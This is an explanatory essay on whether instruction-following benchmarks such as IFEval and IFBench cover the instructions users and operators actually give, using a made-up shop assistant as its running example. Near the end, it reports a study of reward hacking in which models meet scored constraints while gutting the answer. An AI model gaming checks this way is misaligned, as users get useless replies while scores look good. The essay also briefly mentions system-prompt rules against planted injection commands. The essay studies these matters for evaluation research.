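# Do instruction-following test sets cover the instructions that users and operators actually give?

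## What an instruction-following score is supposed to show

Instruction following is a large language model's ability to do what people tell it in ordinary words, such as to write a summary, keep it under 150 words and leave out the names. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, each of which pairs a test set (a fixed collection of prompts) with a rule for scoring the replies. IFEval, one of the best known, has 541 prompts. According to *When Thinking Fails* (2025), a study of reasoning and instruction following, each prompt carries one to three requirements from a list of 25 types, such as word counts, formatting and keywords. A short program checks every requirement, so the score is easy to compute and reproduce.

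People then use these scores to pick a model for work that rarely involves word counts. Whether that is reasonable depends on coverage, meaning whether the test set contains the kinds of instructions people give in real use. Coverage also depends on what someone wants the score to show, because a test set can include most of the instructions relevant to one claim and very few of those relevant to another.

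### Users, operators and a shop

Models receive instructions from both operators and users. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, distinguishes between the two. Operators are the companies and individuals who build products on a model. They mostly instruct it through a system prompt, a standing text that the model receives before the user's first message. Users write in the conversation itself and can adjust the model's behaviour within limits the operator sets. Operators usually don't watch the conversation, so they have to decide in advance what the system prompt should tell the model to do with their customers. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that likewise determines which instructions apply in a given situation.

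Operator instructions can look strange out of context. Askell and Carlsmith describe an airline whose customer-service prompt includes "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to." The airline presumably does not want passengers to mistake a chatbot's remark about the weather for a forecast of delays. Someone writing a test set from word-count and keyword requirements would be unlikely to think of this instruction.

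The rest of this discussion uses a made-up example in which a shop runs a support assistant. In the system prompt, the shop tells the model to keep a warm tone, look up the order before discussing it, grant refunds only within 30 days of delivery, send refunds only to the card used for the purchase, and keep every reply under 120 words. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund and for the steps as a numbered list.

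That makes six constraints, or separate requirements within an instruction. The word limit and the numbered list are verifiable constraints, meaning that a short program can check them from the text of the reply. The other four can't be checked that way. A person or a second language model has to judge warmth. Whether the model looked up the order shows only in the log of its tool calls, which are its requests to outside software such as an order database. Checking the refund rules requires the delivery date and card number in the shop's records. So an 80-word reply with a numbered list passes both automatic checks even if it wrongly promises to refund a kettle 45 days after delivery.

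Rules like these are plausible. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for support agents, has a retail setting in which the model may cancel or modify pending orders and return or exchange delivered ones, but may not swap an item for a different product. The system prompt in *τ²-Bench* (2025) also requires the agent to either write to the customer or make a tool call in each turn, but not both. Researchers wrote these prompts for testing, so they show what a support agent's instructions can look like, but not how common each kind of instruction is.

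### Content validity, and two ways to lose it

A test has content validity if its items represent all the important parts of whatever it claims to measure. The idea comes from psychology and education, where researchers test for constructs, which are things they cannot observe directly, such as depression or mathematical ability. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, explain it with the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire from the 1960s. In 1982, Moran compared the questionnaire with the nine criteria in the American diagnostic manual then in use. It covered six of them well and sleep and eating only partly. It omitted agitation, so it could underestimate the depression of a patient whose main symptom was agitation.

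Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to how people interpret a score and what they do based on it, so strictly the questionnaire itself is neither valid nor invalid. Lin recounts in *From Prompts to Constructs* (2027) that the American testing profession has since adopted this view in its handbook, the *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014). A list of depressive symptoms that omits agitation may still be a good measure of the symptoms it includes.

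One of the two threats Messick names is construct underrepresentation, where a test is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct. A test made up of lengths, keywords and formats would underrepresent the shop's instructions in this way, because it would cover the word limit and the numbered list but not tone, tools or refunds. Even a score of 100 would not show whether a model was excellent or hopeless at the job.

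The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores change for reasons unrelated to the construct. It can make a test too easy. In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Shbita (2026) scored a "model" that answers every prompt with the string AAA. It got 17.55 on IFEval, while GPT-2, an old language model, got 19.72. AAA scores points because a few capital letters stay under any word limit and contain no forbidden word. Almost all of its points come from formatting constraints rather than constraints that depend on content. Since any model can get these points without following instructions, they probably have little effect on the ranking of strong models, but almost none of GPT-2's score can be interpreted as obedience.

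Irrelevant variance can also make a test too hard. A reply may follow the prompt but fail the automated check because the model wrapped it in markdown, the symbols that produce bold type and headings. *When Thinking Fails* therefore uses IFEval's "loose" scoring, which ignores such symbols.

Messick acknowledges that what counts as irrelevant is open to argument. For example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American teaching standards count it as part of "mathematical power". The same question arises about the wording of instructions. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran models on ten variants of each IFEval prompt and credited a model only when it got all ten right. Scores fell by between 22.9% (from 92.1 to 71.0) and 61.8% (from 58.0 to 22.2).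 Part of the fall comes from requiring ten correct answers, since a model that handled each variant correctly 97% of the time, independently, would get all ten right only about 74% of the time. The rest comes from sensitivity to phrasing. That sensitivity is noise to a researcher who wants to know whether a model can keep to a word limit at all, but the shop's customers phrase the same complaint in endless ways, so a test for the shop ought to measure how well the model copes with different phrasings.

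### Three claims a score might support

Suppose a model does well on a test with 25 types of verifiable constraint. Someone could take the score as evidence for any of these:

1. The model obeys these 25 types of constraint.
2. The model obeys instructions in general.
3. The model will obey the instructions of this deployment, for instance the shop's.

The claim about the 25 types is the easiest for a test set to support. The test set needs several prompts for each type, with different tasks and different values, such as word limits of 40 and 400. It does not need to cover other types of instruction.

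To support a claim about instructions in general, the test set needs items from across the whole range, which someone has to define. Otherwise, there must be evidence that success on the tested types goes along with success on the untested ones. Messick calls this generalizability and would look for it in the correlations between tested tasks and other tasks. Training can make such evidence unreliable. Zhou and Shbita point out that Tulu 3, an openly published recipe for training language models, includes a dataset with the same structure as IFEval. A model trained on it may do well on those constraints and badly on unfamiliar ones, much as a musician, in Messick's example, can appear to sight-read well from a score already practised at home. Zhou and Shbita raise this as a danger and do not measure it, but it would weaken the inference from the 25 tested types to all the others.

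In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) observes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities, treating a good score on mathematics problems as an ability to reason mathematically. Lin calls the resulting fault "domain undersampling" and gives the example of a study of moral reasoning that uses only variants of the trolley problem.

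A test set used to support a claim about a deployment can leave out most kinds of instruction, such as writing a poem without the letter e. The shop needs items that combine instructions on refund windows, order look-ups and tone with the sorts of request its customers add. A good general score is not enough to establish the claim if that score is an average. A model that always obeys nine types of instruction and never obeys the tenth will score 90% on a test with equal numbers of each, and the tenth may be refund rules.

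Alaa and colleagues made a similar comparison in medicine. They matched each question in MedQA, a benchmark based on the United States medical licensing exam, to ten doctors' notes from a large academic hospital that involved the same drug or diagnosis. GPT-4 answered 71% of the exam questions correctly but only 28% of the matched real cases. Llama 3 went from 54% to 48%, so it did worse than GPT-4 on the exam but better on the real cases. Alaa and colleagues also sorted the questions and notes into 15 kinds of clinical situation and found that MedQA has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. That imbalance may not explain the drop in scores, because the exam offers a choice of answers and the notes do not, the notes are full of irrelevant detail, and GPT-4 often gave no answer to them at all. The figures do show that accuracy on exam questions did not carry over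 to real patients, even when the drug or diagnosis was the same.

### Including every type, and matching its share

Saying that a test set "covers the instructions people give" can mean that it includes every type of instruction found in use, or that each type appears about as often as it does in use. A test set can include every type but in very different proportions from those found in use.

Say the shop's deployment involves only length limits and refund rules, in equal numbers, and a model obeys 98% of the length limits and 70% of the refund rules. A test set with 90 length items and 10 refund items includes both types. The model scores 95.2% on it. With the shop's own proportions it would score 84%. No type is missing, and the headline number is still eleven points too high. Anyone who reports the two types separately avoids the problem, because the shop can then apply its own weights.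 (A later section turns such comparisons into formulas.)

A test that matches how often instructions occur can also miss rare ones that matter. A shop's instruction to hand a customer over to a human when a product has injured someone might apply once in ten thousand conversations. A representative sample of a few hundred would probably miss it, but the shop would still want it in the test. Messick says tasks should reflect their "functional importance", which he says can mean either what people actually do in the domain, as a job analysis would record it, or what distinguishes experts in it. The two usually favour different tasks. To support the claim about a deployment, a test's builders therefore have to decide how much weight to give to frequency and how much to how serious a failure would be, and report what they chose.

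### How benchmark builders choose their items

The largest check on such habits is *Measuring what Matters*, a review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025). They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning (2018 to 2024) and language processing (2020 to 2024). A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the plainly unsuitable ones, leaving 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 articles that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. The reviewers then answered the same questions about each benchmark: what its authors say it measures, where its items come from, how replies are scored, and what its authors conclude.

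Convenience sampling, which means taking items from datasets that happened to be at hand, was part of the strategy for 27.0% of the benchmarks and the only method for 12.3%. (It is unclear from the article whether the larger figure includes the smaller, so the two should not be added.) Only 17.1% used random sampling, in which the builders define a space of tasks and draw from it by chance. Targeted sampling, in which they define the space and pick items from it on purpose, was much more common, at 55.2%. Targeted sampling is a sensible way to include every type of task, even the rare ones, but it doesn't show how often each type occurs. A random sample of real use is the natural way to measure that.

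Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% used only tasks their authors had constructed. Of the articles, 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. That count is generous because it includes articles whose authors merely suggested that their design captures users' intentions better.

When asked whether an article's claims stayed within its own definition of what it measured, the reviewers answered yes 435 times and no 18 times. This goes against the complaint that researchers overstate what their scores show. If people do read a narrow score as a general ability, the fault may lie less with the articles that introduce benchmarks than with those who quote the scores afterwards, or with definitions broad enough to permit almost any claim.

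The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. More important here, the figures cover benchmarks of all kinds, including those for reasoning (18.5%), alignment (8.1%) and code generation (5.7%). They make it plausible that instruction-following sets have gaps, but we can only locate those gaps by counting what the sets contain. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

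## Classifying instructions so that tests and real use can be compared

To find what a test set omits, researchers have to sort its instructions and a sample of real ones into the same types and compare the share of each type. They have published many lists of types, but the lists draw on different material, and one based on chat requests looks quite different from one based on system prompts.

### Six lists and where they came from

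Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* and sorted its 25 types of constraint into nine groups: keywords (four types), length (four), detectable format (six), detectable content such as a postscript (two), upper and lower case (three), the start and end of the reply (two), combination (two), language (one) and punctuation (one). They chose types they considered "either easy to verify or common in real-world applications", so a constraint can qualify by being easy to check even if people rarely ask for it. A ban on commas is probably an example.

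Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *WILDIFEVAL*, started from requests that people typed into Chatbot Arena, a public website for trying out language models. They combined earlier lists with a look at the most frequent words in users' constraints and settled on eight types:

- include or avoid something
- focus or emphasis
- editing an existing text
- ensuring quality, such as accuracy or coherence
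- length
- format and structure
- persona and role
- style and tone

They kept only the first message of each conversation and dropped coding tasks and messages in languages other than English. They then kept the 10% of the remaining messages that a model most confidently classed as requests with constraints. Instructions that typically come up later in a conversation, or in programming, therefore had little chance to influence the list.

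To build *CFBench*, a Chinese benchmark, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) began with 800,000 queries from chatbot websites and over 300,000 items from language-processing tasks. They filtered these down to about 30,000 instructions, from which GPT-4 extracted some 5,000 distinct constraints. Three experts reduced those to 1,000 and sorted them into ten categories and 25 subcategories. Six of the categories are content, numerical, stylistic, format, linguistic (grammar, dialect, rhyme) and situation (a role or set of circumstances). The other four are example constraints, which require the model to infer a pattern from samples; inverse constraints, which exclude something; rule constraints, which set out a procedure; and contradictory constraints, such as a request for a five-character quatrain of 1,000 words. The categories overlap, so an instruction like "Never use the word *cheap*" is both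 a content constraint and an inverse constraint.

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests judge models, the language models that decide whether a reply fulfils a constraint. It merges the lists of several earlier papers into 54 subcategories under seven categories: numerical, format, content, linguistic, style, situation and action. Action covers things the model must do, such as outline a plot or refuse questions about religion. The paper separately records how constraints combine. "Single" means one constraint alone, and "and" means several at once. "Chain" is a sequence of tasks, each with its own constraints, and in "selection" a condition determines which branch applies. Any of these can be nested inside another.

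The remaining two lists come from system prompts. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, gathered 1,309 of them from companies' publications and community collections. They coded 41 prompts line by line, which gave 51 codes and seven themes. They then ran a clustering tool based on a language model over the whole collection and regrouped its 240 concepts into seven new topics:

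- the AI's role and identity
- capabilities and domain specifics
- communication style and structure
- compliance, safety and security
- deployment and operation, which includes the available tools
- intrinsic values and principles, such as objectivity
- response quality

In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) sorted passages from 407 prompts by function. The prompts came from 62 vendors, and most were leaked or reconstructed. A simple program put each paragraph-like block into one of eight groups: tool/protocol, safety policy, legal and intellectual property, formatting/style, identity/persona, memory/context, injection boundary and other. Injection-boundary text tells the model to ignore commands planted in a web page or email.

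### Matching the lists

The table below matches the categories by their definitions, and some of the matches are loose. A dash means that a list has no separate category for that type. The table omits the catch-all "other" and CFBench's example and contradictory constraints, which concern how someone states a requirement or whether two requirements clash.

| Type of instruction | IFEval | WildIFEval | IF-RewardBench | CFBench | Neumann and colleagues | Patsakis and colleagues |
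|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and number | Length | Length | Numerical | Numerical | Communication style and structure | Formatting/style |
| Layout and file format | Detectable format | Format and structure | Format | Format | Communication style and structure | Formatting/style |
| Language, grammar, spelling | Language; case; punctuation | – | Linguistic | Linguistic | Communication style and structure | Formatting/style |
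| Style and tone | – | Style and tone | Style | Stylistic | Communication style and structure | Formatting/style |
| Words or content to include, stress or avoid | Keywords; detectable content; start/end | Include/avoid; focus/emphasis | Content | Content; inverse | – | – |
| Tasks and procedures | Combination | Editing | Action | Rule | – | Tool/protocol |
| Accuracy and general quality | – | Ensure quality | – | – | Response quality | – |
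| Identity, role, situation | – | Persona and role | Situation | Situation | AI role and identity | Identity/persona |
| Abilities and principles | – | – | – | – | Capabilities and domain specifics; values and principles | – |
| Tool use | – | – | – | – | Deployment and operation | Tool/protocol |
| Memory and context | – | – | – | – | – | Memory/context |
| Safety and security | – | – | – | – | Compliance, safety and security | Safety policy; injection boundary |
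| Law and copyright | – | – | – | – | Compliance, safety and security | Legal/IP |

IFEval has no groups for tool use, memory, identity or legal rules, all of which appear in system prompts. The lists that draw on user requests include identity, because users also ask a model to play a role, but they have no category for tools, memory or the law. That probably reflects their source material, since someone typing a first message into a chat website has few tools to write rules about.

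The system-prompt lists, by contrast, make too few distinctions about the wording and layout of replies. In one of them, the category "Communication style and structure" covers four rows of the table, so an audit using only that list could not distinguish operators' requests for word limits from their requests for warmth. An audit comparing tests with real use needs the finer distinctions of the benchmark lists for wording and layout, and the finer distinctions of the system-prompt lists for everything else.

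A benchmark with a dash in the table may still contain items of that type. For example, Wen and colleagues classify refusing religious questions under "action", while an operator might call it a safety policy. The number of types a benchmark covers also depends on who classifies its items. Zhang and colleagues credit IFEval with four of their ten categories, presumably content, numerical, format and linguistic. But IFEval's forbidden words and comma ban would fit "inverse" just as well, which would bring the count to five. Someone has to label the individual items to settle such cases.

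Lists can also narrow a test set when its builders use them as filters. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) built *SEQUOR*, a benchmark of long conversations, with constraints extracted from the same chat logs as WildIFEval, but they accepted only four categories: linguistic, style, format and number. They left out content constraints because these were harder to extract and rarely apply across many tasks. They then paired each remaining constraint with 100 random tasks and kept it only if every judge model found it applicable to at least 70 of them. They also removed constraints that models tend to satisfy unasked and constraints on which the judge models often disagreed. Real people wrote the 1,446 constraints that remain, but these are not necessarily representative of the constraints in real conversations. A rule about refunds, for example, could hardly have survived, because it makes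 no sense for most tasks.

### What a type leaves out

Two instructions of the same type can make very different demands on a model, depending on who gives them. *PROMPTPRISM* (Jeoung, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a scheme for describing prompts, therefore records who is speaking (system, user, assistant or tool) separately from what the text does (set a task, assign a persona, limit the output and so on). "Answer in two sentences" is a length constraint whoever gives it, but the user's version may have no force if the operator has asked for exactly one sentence.

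Judge models handle such conflicts badly. Wen and colleagues had 16 of them rank replies to prompts that mostly put system and user instructions in conflict. Fourteen produced rankings that ran against the correct order, often because they favoured the reply that obeyed the user. An audit that doesn't record who gave each instruction would miss these conflicts.

Many instructions apply only under a condition. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of instructions for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), distinguishes constraints that the prompt states plainly, those that a condition triggers, and those that the model has to infer from examples. By its count, IFEval has none of the last two kinds. On AGENTIF, GPT-4o satisfied 58.0% of the plain constraints and 35.1% of the conditional ones. Testing a conditional instruction such as "If the customer mentions an injury,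 hand over to a human" requires some conversations that mention an injury and some that don't, because a model that hands over every customer would pass if every conversation mentioned one.

Instructions also differ in how long they last. Neumann and colleagues describe system prompts as guidelines that hold throughout a conversation, while user prompts mostly concern the immediate exchange. Users also set standing rules, and then change them. Canaverde and colleagues ran 50-turn conversations in which constraints stayed fixed, accumulated or replaced one another. Average accuracy fell by 26% from the first turn to the last with a single constraint set at the start, and by 63% when further constraints were added one by one. A test with one message per prompt, like IFEval, cannot measure this decline even if it includes the right types of instruction.

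Some constraints apply to the whole reply and others to only part of it. Most of IFEval's constraints apply to the whole reply, such as "your entire response should be in English, capital letters only". "Generate 10 titles, each no more than 8 words" limits the length of each title, so a program has to find the titles before it can check their length. Wen and colleagues warn that code often can't find such parts reliably.

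An instruction may also govern what the model does before it replies. Qi and colleagues' tool constraints include using the right parameters and not accessing the internet. Two models can give identical replies even if only one followed such a rule.

Whether a program can check an instruction is separate from the instruction's type. Qi and colleagues check every constraint with code, a judge model or both. To check that an abstract has at least 100 words, for example, a model first picks out the abstract and a program then counts the words. Whether a program can check an instruction also depends on what the test records. It can easily check the shop's order look-up if the test logs tool calls, but not if the test keeps only the reply. Zhou and colleagues concede that a program can fully verify very few instructions.

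### Labelling, step by step

The labeller first has to choose whether to count prompts, constraints, sentences or words, and the choice can reverse the result. Neumann and colleagues score both whole prompts and sentence-level pieces, because how many prompts mention a topic is a different measure from how much of their text covers it. Patsakis and colleagues count words and assign each block wholly to its dominant function, so one sentence about safety in a long paragraph about tools counts as tool text, although they note that a single sentence can carry a decisive policy.

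The constraint is usually the best unit for a coverage audit because benchmarks score constraints. Word counts are useful for other purposes, such as estimating how much text comes before a rule.

The next step is to split the text into constraints. Wen and colleagues ask for items that are atomic, meaning one requirement each, but that a reader can understand without the rest of the list. Their annotators also correct lists that omit a requirement, invent one, misstate one or keep one that no longer applies. People can still split the same text differently. Lior and colleagues show their splitting model an example in which a user wants a blog post that answers eleven questions about toasters. The example solution lists eight constraints, but someone else could reasonably list eleven. Conventions also differ on the basic task, which Lior and colleagues separate from the constraints and Wen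 and colleagues include in the checklist. Using the same convention for the test set and the real instructions matters more than which convention an auditor picks.

Long system prompts need more care because a rule may depend on a definition several pages earlier. Qi and colleagues cut each prompt into self-contained blocks, had GPT-4o extract the constraints from each, and searched the other blocks for missing details. People checked the results, which came to 8,415 constraints in 707 instructions.

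Each constraint is then labeled by type. Lior and colleagues had a model choose exactly one type per constraint, for simplicity, and acknowledge that some constraints fit several. Wen and colleagues had annotators mark every type that applied. In *MCJudgeBench* (2026), another test of judge models, a model proposes one type, and people then revise it and may add others. Several labels suit real instructions better, because an instruction like "Bold all adjectives that express feelings" is about both layout and grammar, and a single label would miss one of them. With several labels, the shares of all types can add up to more than 100%, so the auditor should state them as shares of constraints, not of labels.

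At least two people should label some of the same constraints independently, ideally without knowing which come from the test set. Simple agreement between them can flatter the result when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the share of items on which the two people agree. C is the agreement expected by chance if each person used the labels at the same rates but ignored the items. To get C, multiply the two people's rates for each label and add the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

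Suppose two people go through 100 constraints and mark which ones concern tool use. Both say yes to 5 and both say no to 85. Each also says yes to 5 that the other rejects. They agree on 90 of 100, so A is 0.90. Each said yes 10% of the time and no 90% of the time, so C is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. On the scale that Zhang and colleagues use, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". The 90% agreement is a fairly weak result, mostly because most of the constraints were easy to reject. Kappa was also well below raw agreement when Wen and colleagues' annotators judged whether replies had followed constraints, which is a different task from labelling types. They agreed 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.67.

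Both people in the example get a 10% share for tool use, even though they agree on only 5 of the 15 constraints that either of them marked. A coverage audit compares shares, and matching shares don't prove that anyone has labelled the constraints correctly. It is also better to compute kappa for each type than once for the whole list, because good agreement on length can hide disagreement about tools. This is the natural method when constraints can have several labels, since each type becomes a yes-or-no question.

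Programs and models that label need the same check. Patsakis and colleagues tested theirs on 48 blocks, six from each group, and found 35 right (73%). For tool/protocol, the group on which their main finding depends, it was four out of six. They scored these blocks automatically as well, so the check is weaker than one by independent people. (A later section shows how to correct shares for labelling errors.)

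### The shop's system prompt, line by line

The made-up shop's system prompt has five lines, each with one constraint. The operator sets all five, and they apply for the whole conversation.

| Line | Type | Applies when | Governs | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a warm tone. | Style and tone | Always | The whole reply | A person or judge model |
| Look up the order before discussing it. | Tool use | An order comes up | The process | The log of tool calls and the reply |
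| Grant refunds only within 30 days of delivery. | Tasks and procedures | The customer wants a refund | The decision, and the part of the reply that announces it | The delivery date, the log and the reply |
| Send refunds only to the card used for the purchase. | Tasks and procedures | The model grants a refund | The process | The card number and the log |
| Keep every reply under 120 words. | Length and number | Always | The whole reply | A program that counts words |

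The customer also wants a numbered list, which is a layout constraint from a user. It applies to the steps and probably lasts for one reply.

The refund rules are the hardest to place, although the shop presumably cares about them most. The nearest type in WildIFEval's list is include/avoid, which doesn't capture their purpose. They would count as actions in IF-RewardBench and as rules in CFBench. Among Neumann and colleagues' topics, they might fit under capabilities, as limits on what the assistant may do. Two careful people could easily disagree, so the shop's auditor should add a type for business rules, write down what it does and doesn't cover, try it on a small batch, and only then measure kappa on fresh constraints.

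The prompt also shows that the results can depend on whether we count constraints or words. One of its five constraints and seven of its 35 words are about the look-up, so tool use makes up 20% by either count. If the shop adds 165 words describing its order database, without any new rule, tool use is still one constraint in five but takes up 172 of 200 words, or 86%.

### How "format" can hide a gap

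IFEval's "detectable format" category includes JSON (a layout that software can read), titles, bullet points and picking an answer from a list of options. Patsakis and colleagues also count the citation rules of search assistants as formatting. If format makes up 20% of the constraints in both a test set and a deployment, coverage can look perfect even when the test omits some kinds of format constraint. For example, if the test's format items are all JSON and bullet points, and half of the deployment's are citation rules, then a tenth of the deployment's constraints have no test item.

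The two kinds of format also require different abilities, since a model that always writes valid JSON may still cite the wrong page. A program can check whether a reply is valid JSON and whether every paragraph ends with a link, but not whether the linked page supports the paragraph.

"Include/avoid" has the same problem. It covers both IFEval's forbidden words and the airline's rule against discussing the weather. A model could keep the word "weather" out of its reply and still tell a passenger to expect heavy snow at noon.

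Finer categories help only up to a point. CFBench divides format into widely used standards such as JSON, layouts for a particular request such as headings and bullet points, and formats for specialised fields such as medical records. A citation rule could fit either of the last two. With IF-RewardBench's 54 subcategories, a sample of 500 constraints would leave about nine for each, too few for a reliable estimate, and labellers would have more boundaries to disagree about. A workable compromise is to start with a dozen or so broad types and split any type whose instructions need different checks, as JSON and citations do.

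## What the widely used test sets contain

Researchers have published dozens of instruction-following benchmarks, and *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* lists 36. Only a few are widely known. *Enhancing and Assessing Instruction-Following with Fine-Grained Instruction Variants* (2024) names IFEval, FollowBench and InFoBench as three of the most popular, and IFBench joined them in 2025. In IFEval and IFBench, a program checks every constraint. FollowBench and InFoBench also contain constraints that only a person or a judge model can assess, so comparing the two pairs shows how much the choice of checker affects what a test contains.

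### How IFEval's prompts came about

Zhou and colleagues started from their list of 25 constraint types, not from instructions that people had given. They could have attached several constraints to a simple request such as "write an essay". But some of the constraints would then have contradicted each other, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, and the wording would always have been the same. So they made the prompts in four steps:

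1. They generated base prompts and added one to three randomly chosen constraints to the end of each.
2. They showed a language model a few worked examples, had it pick out illogical prompts, and removed those.
3. They had a model rephrase every remaining prompt.
4. They checked and edited the prompts one by one by hand.

The constraint types were drawn at random, so how often a type appears in the 541 prompts doesn't indicate how often people want it. If each type was equally likely to be drawn, the six format types together would appear about six times as often as the single type about the language of the reply. The constraints were also combined at random, except that the second step removed contradictory combinations.

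Eleven of the 25 instruction types set a numerical target or limit, such as how many bullet points to use or how many times a letter should appear. Even the two types that Zhou and colleagues call "detectable content", postscripts and placeholders, can be checked without knowing what the reply is about.

The prompts are more varied than this list, because each also contains a task. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks who built the first artificial ice rink and wants a name, location and year in fewer than 487 words. The sample answer has about ten words, so the limit made no difference. In another, the user wants a funny, memorable name for a new time zone, and the model must repeat the request before answering. The program scores whether the model repeated the request, not whether the name is funny.

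IFEval's prompts include some requests for humour, but none of its scored constraints do. A coverage audit should label only the scored constraints, not whole prompts, so it would count no requests for humour in IFEval.

### Why "write with a funny tone" was left out

Zhou and colleagues use the instruction to be funny as an example of one with an unclear standard. Two readers can disagree about whether a reply is funny without either being wrong. There were also practical reasons to prefer instructions that a short program can check. Human raters are slow and expensive, and a different group may reach different verdicts, while a judge model may be wrong. A program gives everyone the same verdict at almost no cost.

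*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of marking five models' replies to the same 50 instructions. Experts took 24 hours and cost $1,416, so having them mark all 500 of the benchmark's instructions would have cost about $14,000. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, cost $187.50 and matched the experts' majority verdict 84% of the time. GPT-4 took an hour, cost $19.40 and matched that verdict 89% of the time.

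Some of GPT-4's mistakes were basic. It accepted a 17-character string as having 20 characters. It also judged that an eviction notice included the tenant's name when the reply had only restated the instruction to write the notice. But the experts often disagreed among themselves too. On 30% to 40% of the questions, one of the three experts disagreed with the other two for at least two of the five models. When Qin and colleagues switched to a newer version of GPT-4 as the judge, the scores of all six models in their main comparison fell by between 3.9 and 6.0 points. The models stayed in the same order, but a score from one judge can't be compared with a score from the other.

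Zhou and colleagues had good reasons in 2023 to insist on checking responses with programs. Cost is now a much weaker reason, because judge models are cheap. Reliability is still some reason to use programs, given how many judge models recently got conflicts between system and user instructions wrong.

Requiring that a program can check every constraint also changes the constraints that are included. In IFEval, a title has to be in double angle brackets, and one type of length constraint requires three asterisks between paragraphs. People often want titles and paragraphs, but they rarely care about these symbols, which help the program find the right piece of text. A model that writes a good title without the brackets fails the check. Zhou and colleagues seem to have known that this differs from ordinary use, since they planned to make their prompts and constraints "more related to real-world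 applications".

### IFBench: real requests, added constraints

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built IFBench to test whether models with high IFEval scores could also follow constraints they hadn't been trained on. IFBench has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, and leading models did much worse on it than on IFEval.

Some of the constraints came from people outside the research team, who described constraints they had tried with language models. The researchers wrote others to cover skills such as counting and copying. They then kept only constraints that a short Python function could easily check. The published list doesn't mark which types came from users, so we can't tell how much of the users' feedback was kept.

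Pyatkin and colleagues also looked for difficult constraints, which probably took the set further from everyday use, since models already handle many ordinary requests well. The 58 types fall into seven groups:

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 14 | An emoji at the end of every sentence |
| Words | 13 | Only words whose length is a prime number |
| Custom | 11 | Multiples of 7 between 10 and 50 |
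| Count | 9 | At least a given number of pronouns |
| Ratio | 5 | Two statements for every question |
| Sentence | 3 | Each sentence longer than the last by a fixed number of words |
| Copy | 3 | Repeat the request with its first word changed |

A few of these constraints are easy to imagine in real use, such as filling in a fixed template or producing a table that spreadsheets can read, but many others are word puzzles. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints may seem "unnatural or contrived" and that many constraints people use have no answer that a program can easily verify. Strange constraints are useful for testing whether a model can follow unfamiliar rules, because it is unlikely to have practised something like writing in words of prime length. Success on them doesn't suggest that people give such rules.

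The requests are more natural. All but those in the custom group come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Pyatkin and colleagues used requests that the collection's publishers had held back. Ai2 (2026), the research institute behind IFBench, argues that this grounds the test in real-world use. It quotes Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, who says the prompts use casual language and vary widely in tone and length. The requests are a real improvement on ones written for a test, but the people who wrote them didn't write the constraints that make up the rest of each prompt.

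A test made in the same way as IFBench could take the message from the customer with the cracked kettle and add "No two consecutive words can share the same first letter." Human annotators checked that IFBench's constraints and requests were compatible, so that a request for a summary, for example, wouldn't come with a constraint about code. The kettle prompt might well pass such a check, since a model could write a refund reply under that rule, even though no customer would ask for one.

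The combination also differs from a real instruction because a real constraint usually serves the task. The shop wants replies under 120 words because customers don't read long ones, and a model can infer from this that it should keep the refund steps and cut the pleasantries. An added constraint has no such purpose. Any constraints in the user's original request go unscored, so if the customer wanted the steps as a numbered list, ignoring that wouldn't lower the model's score. Two of the copy constraints even tell the model not to answer the request, so for those it hardly matters whether a real person wrote the request.

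Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested how well models still answer a request when a constraint is added to it. Three judge models rated replies from 1 to 10, with and without the constraint. All the models compared answered well without it and worse with it, and the drop was largest for the models that satisfied the most constraints. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with an explanation that scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The judges gave that reply 2.00, while IFBench's program gave it full credit.

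Some instructions unavoidably lower the quality of a response. Nobody can write a good one-sentence summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet. But a response can easily include five numbers and still explain its subject. A user who wanted five numbers would want them in the answer, and would count DeepSeek's reply as a failure.

Pyatkin and colleagues also made a version in which the model first answers a request and the user then asks it to rewrite the answer to meet a constraint. People do revise answers this way, so the format is more natural, but the constraints are of the same kind.

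### Letting in what a program can't check

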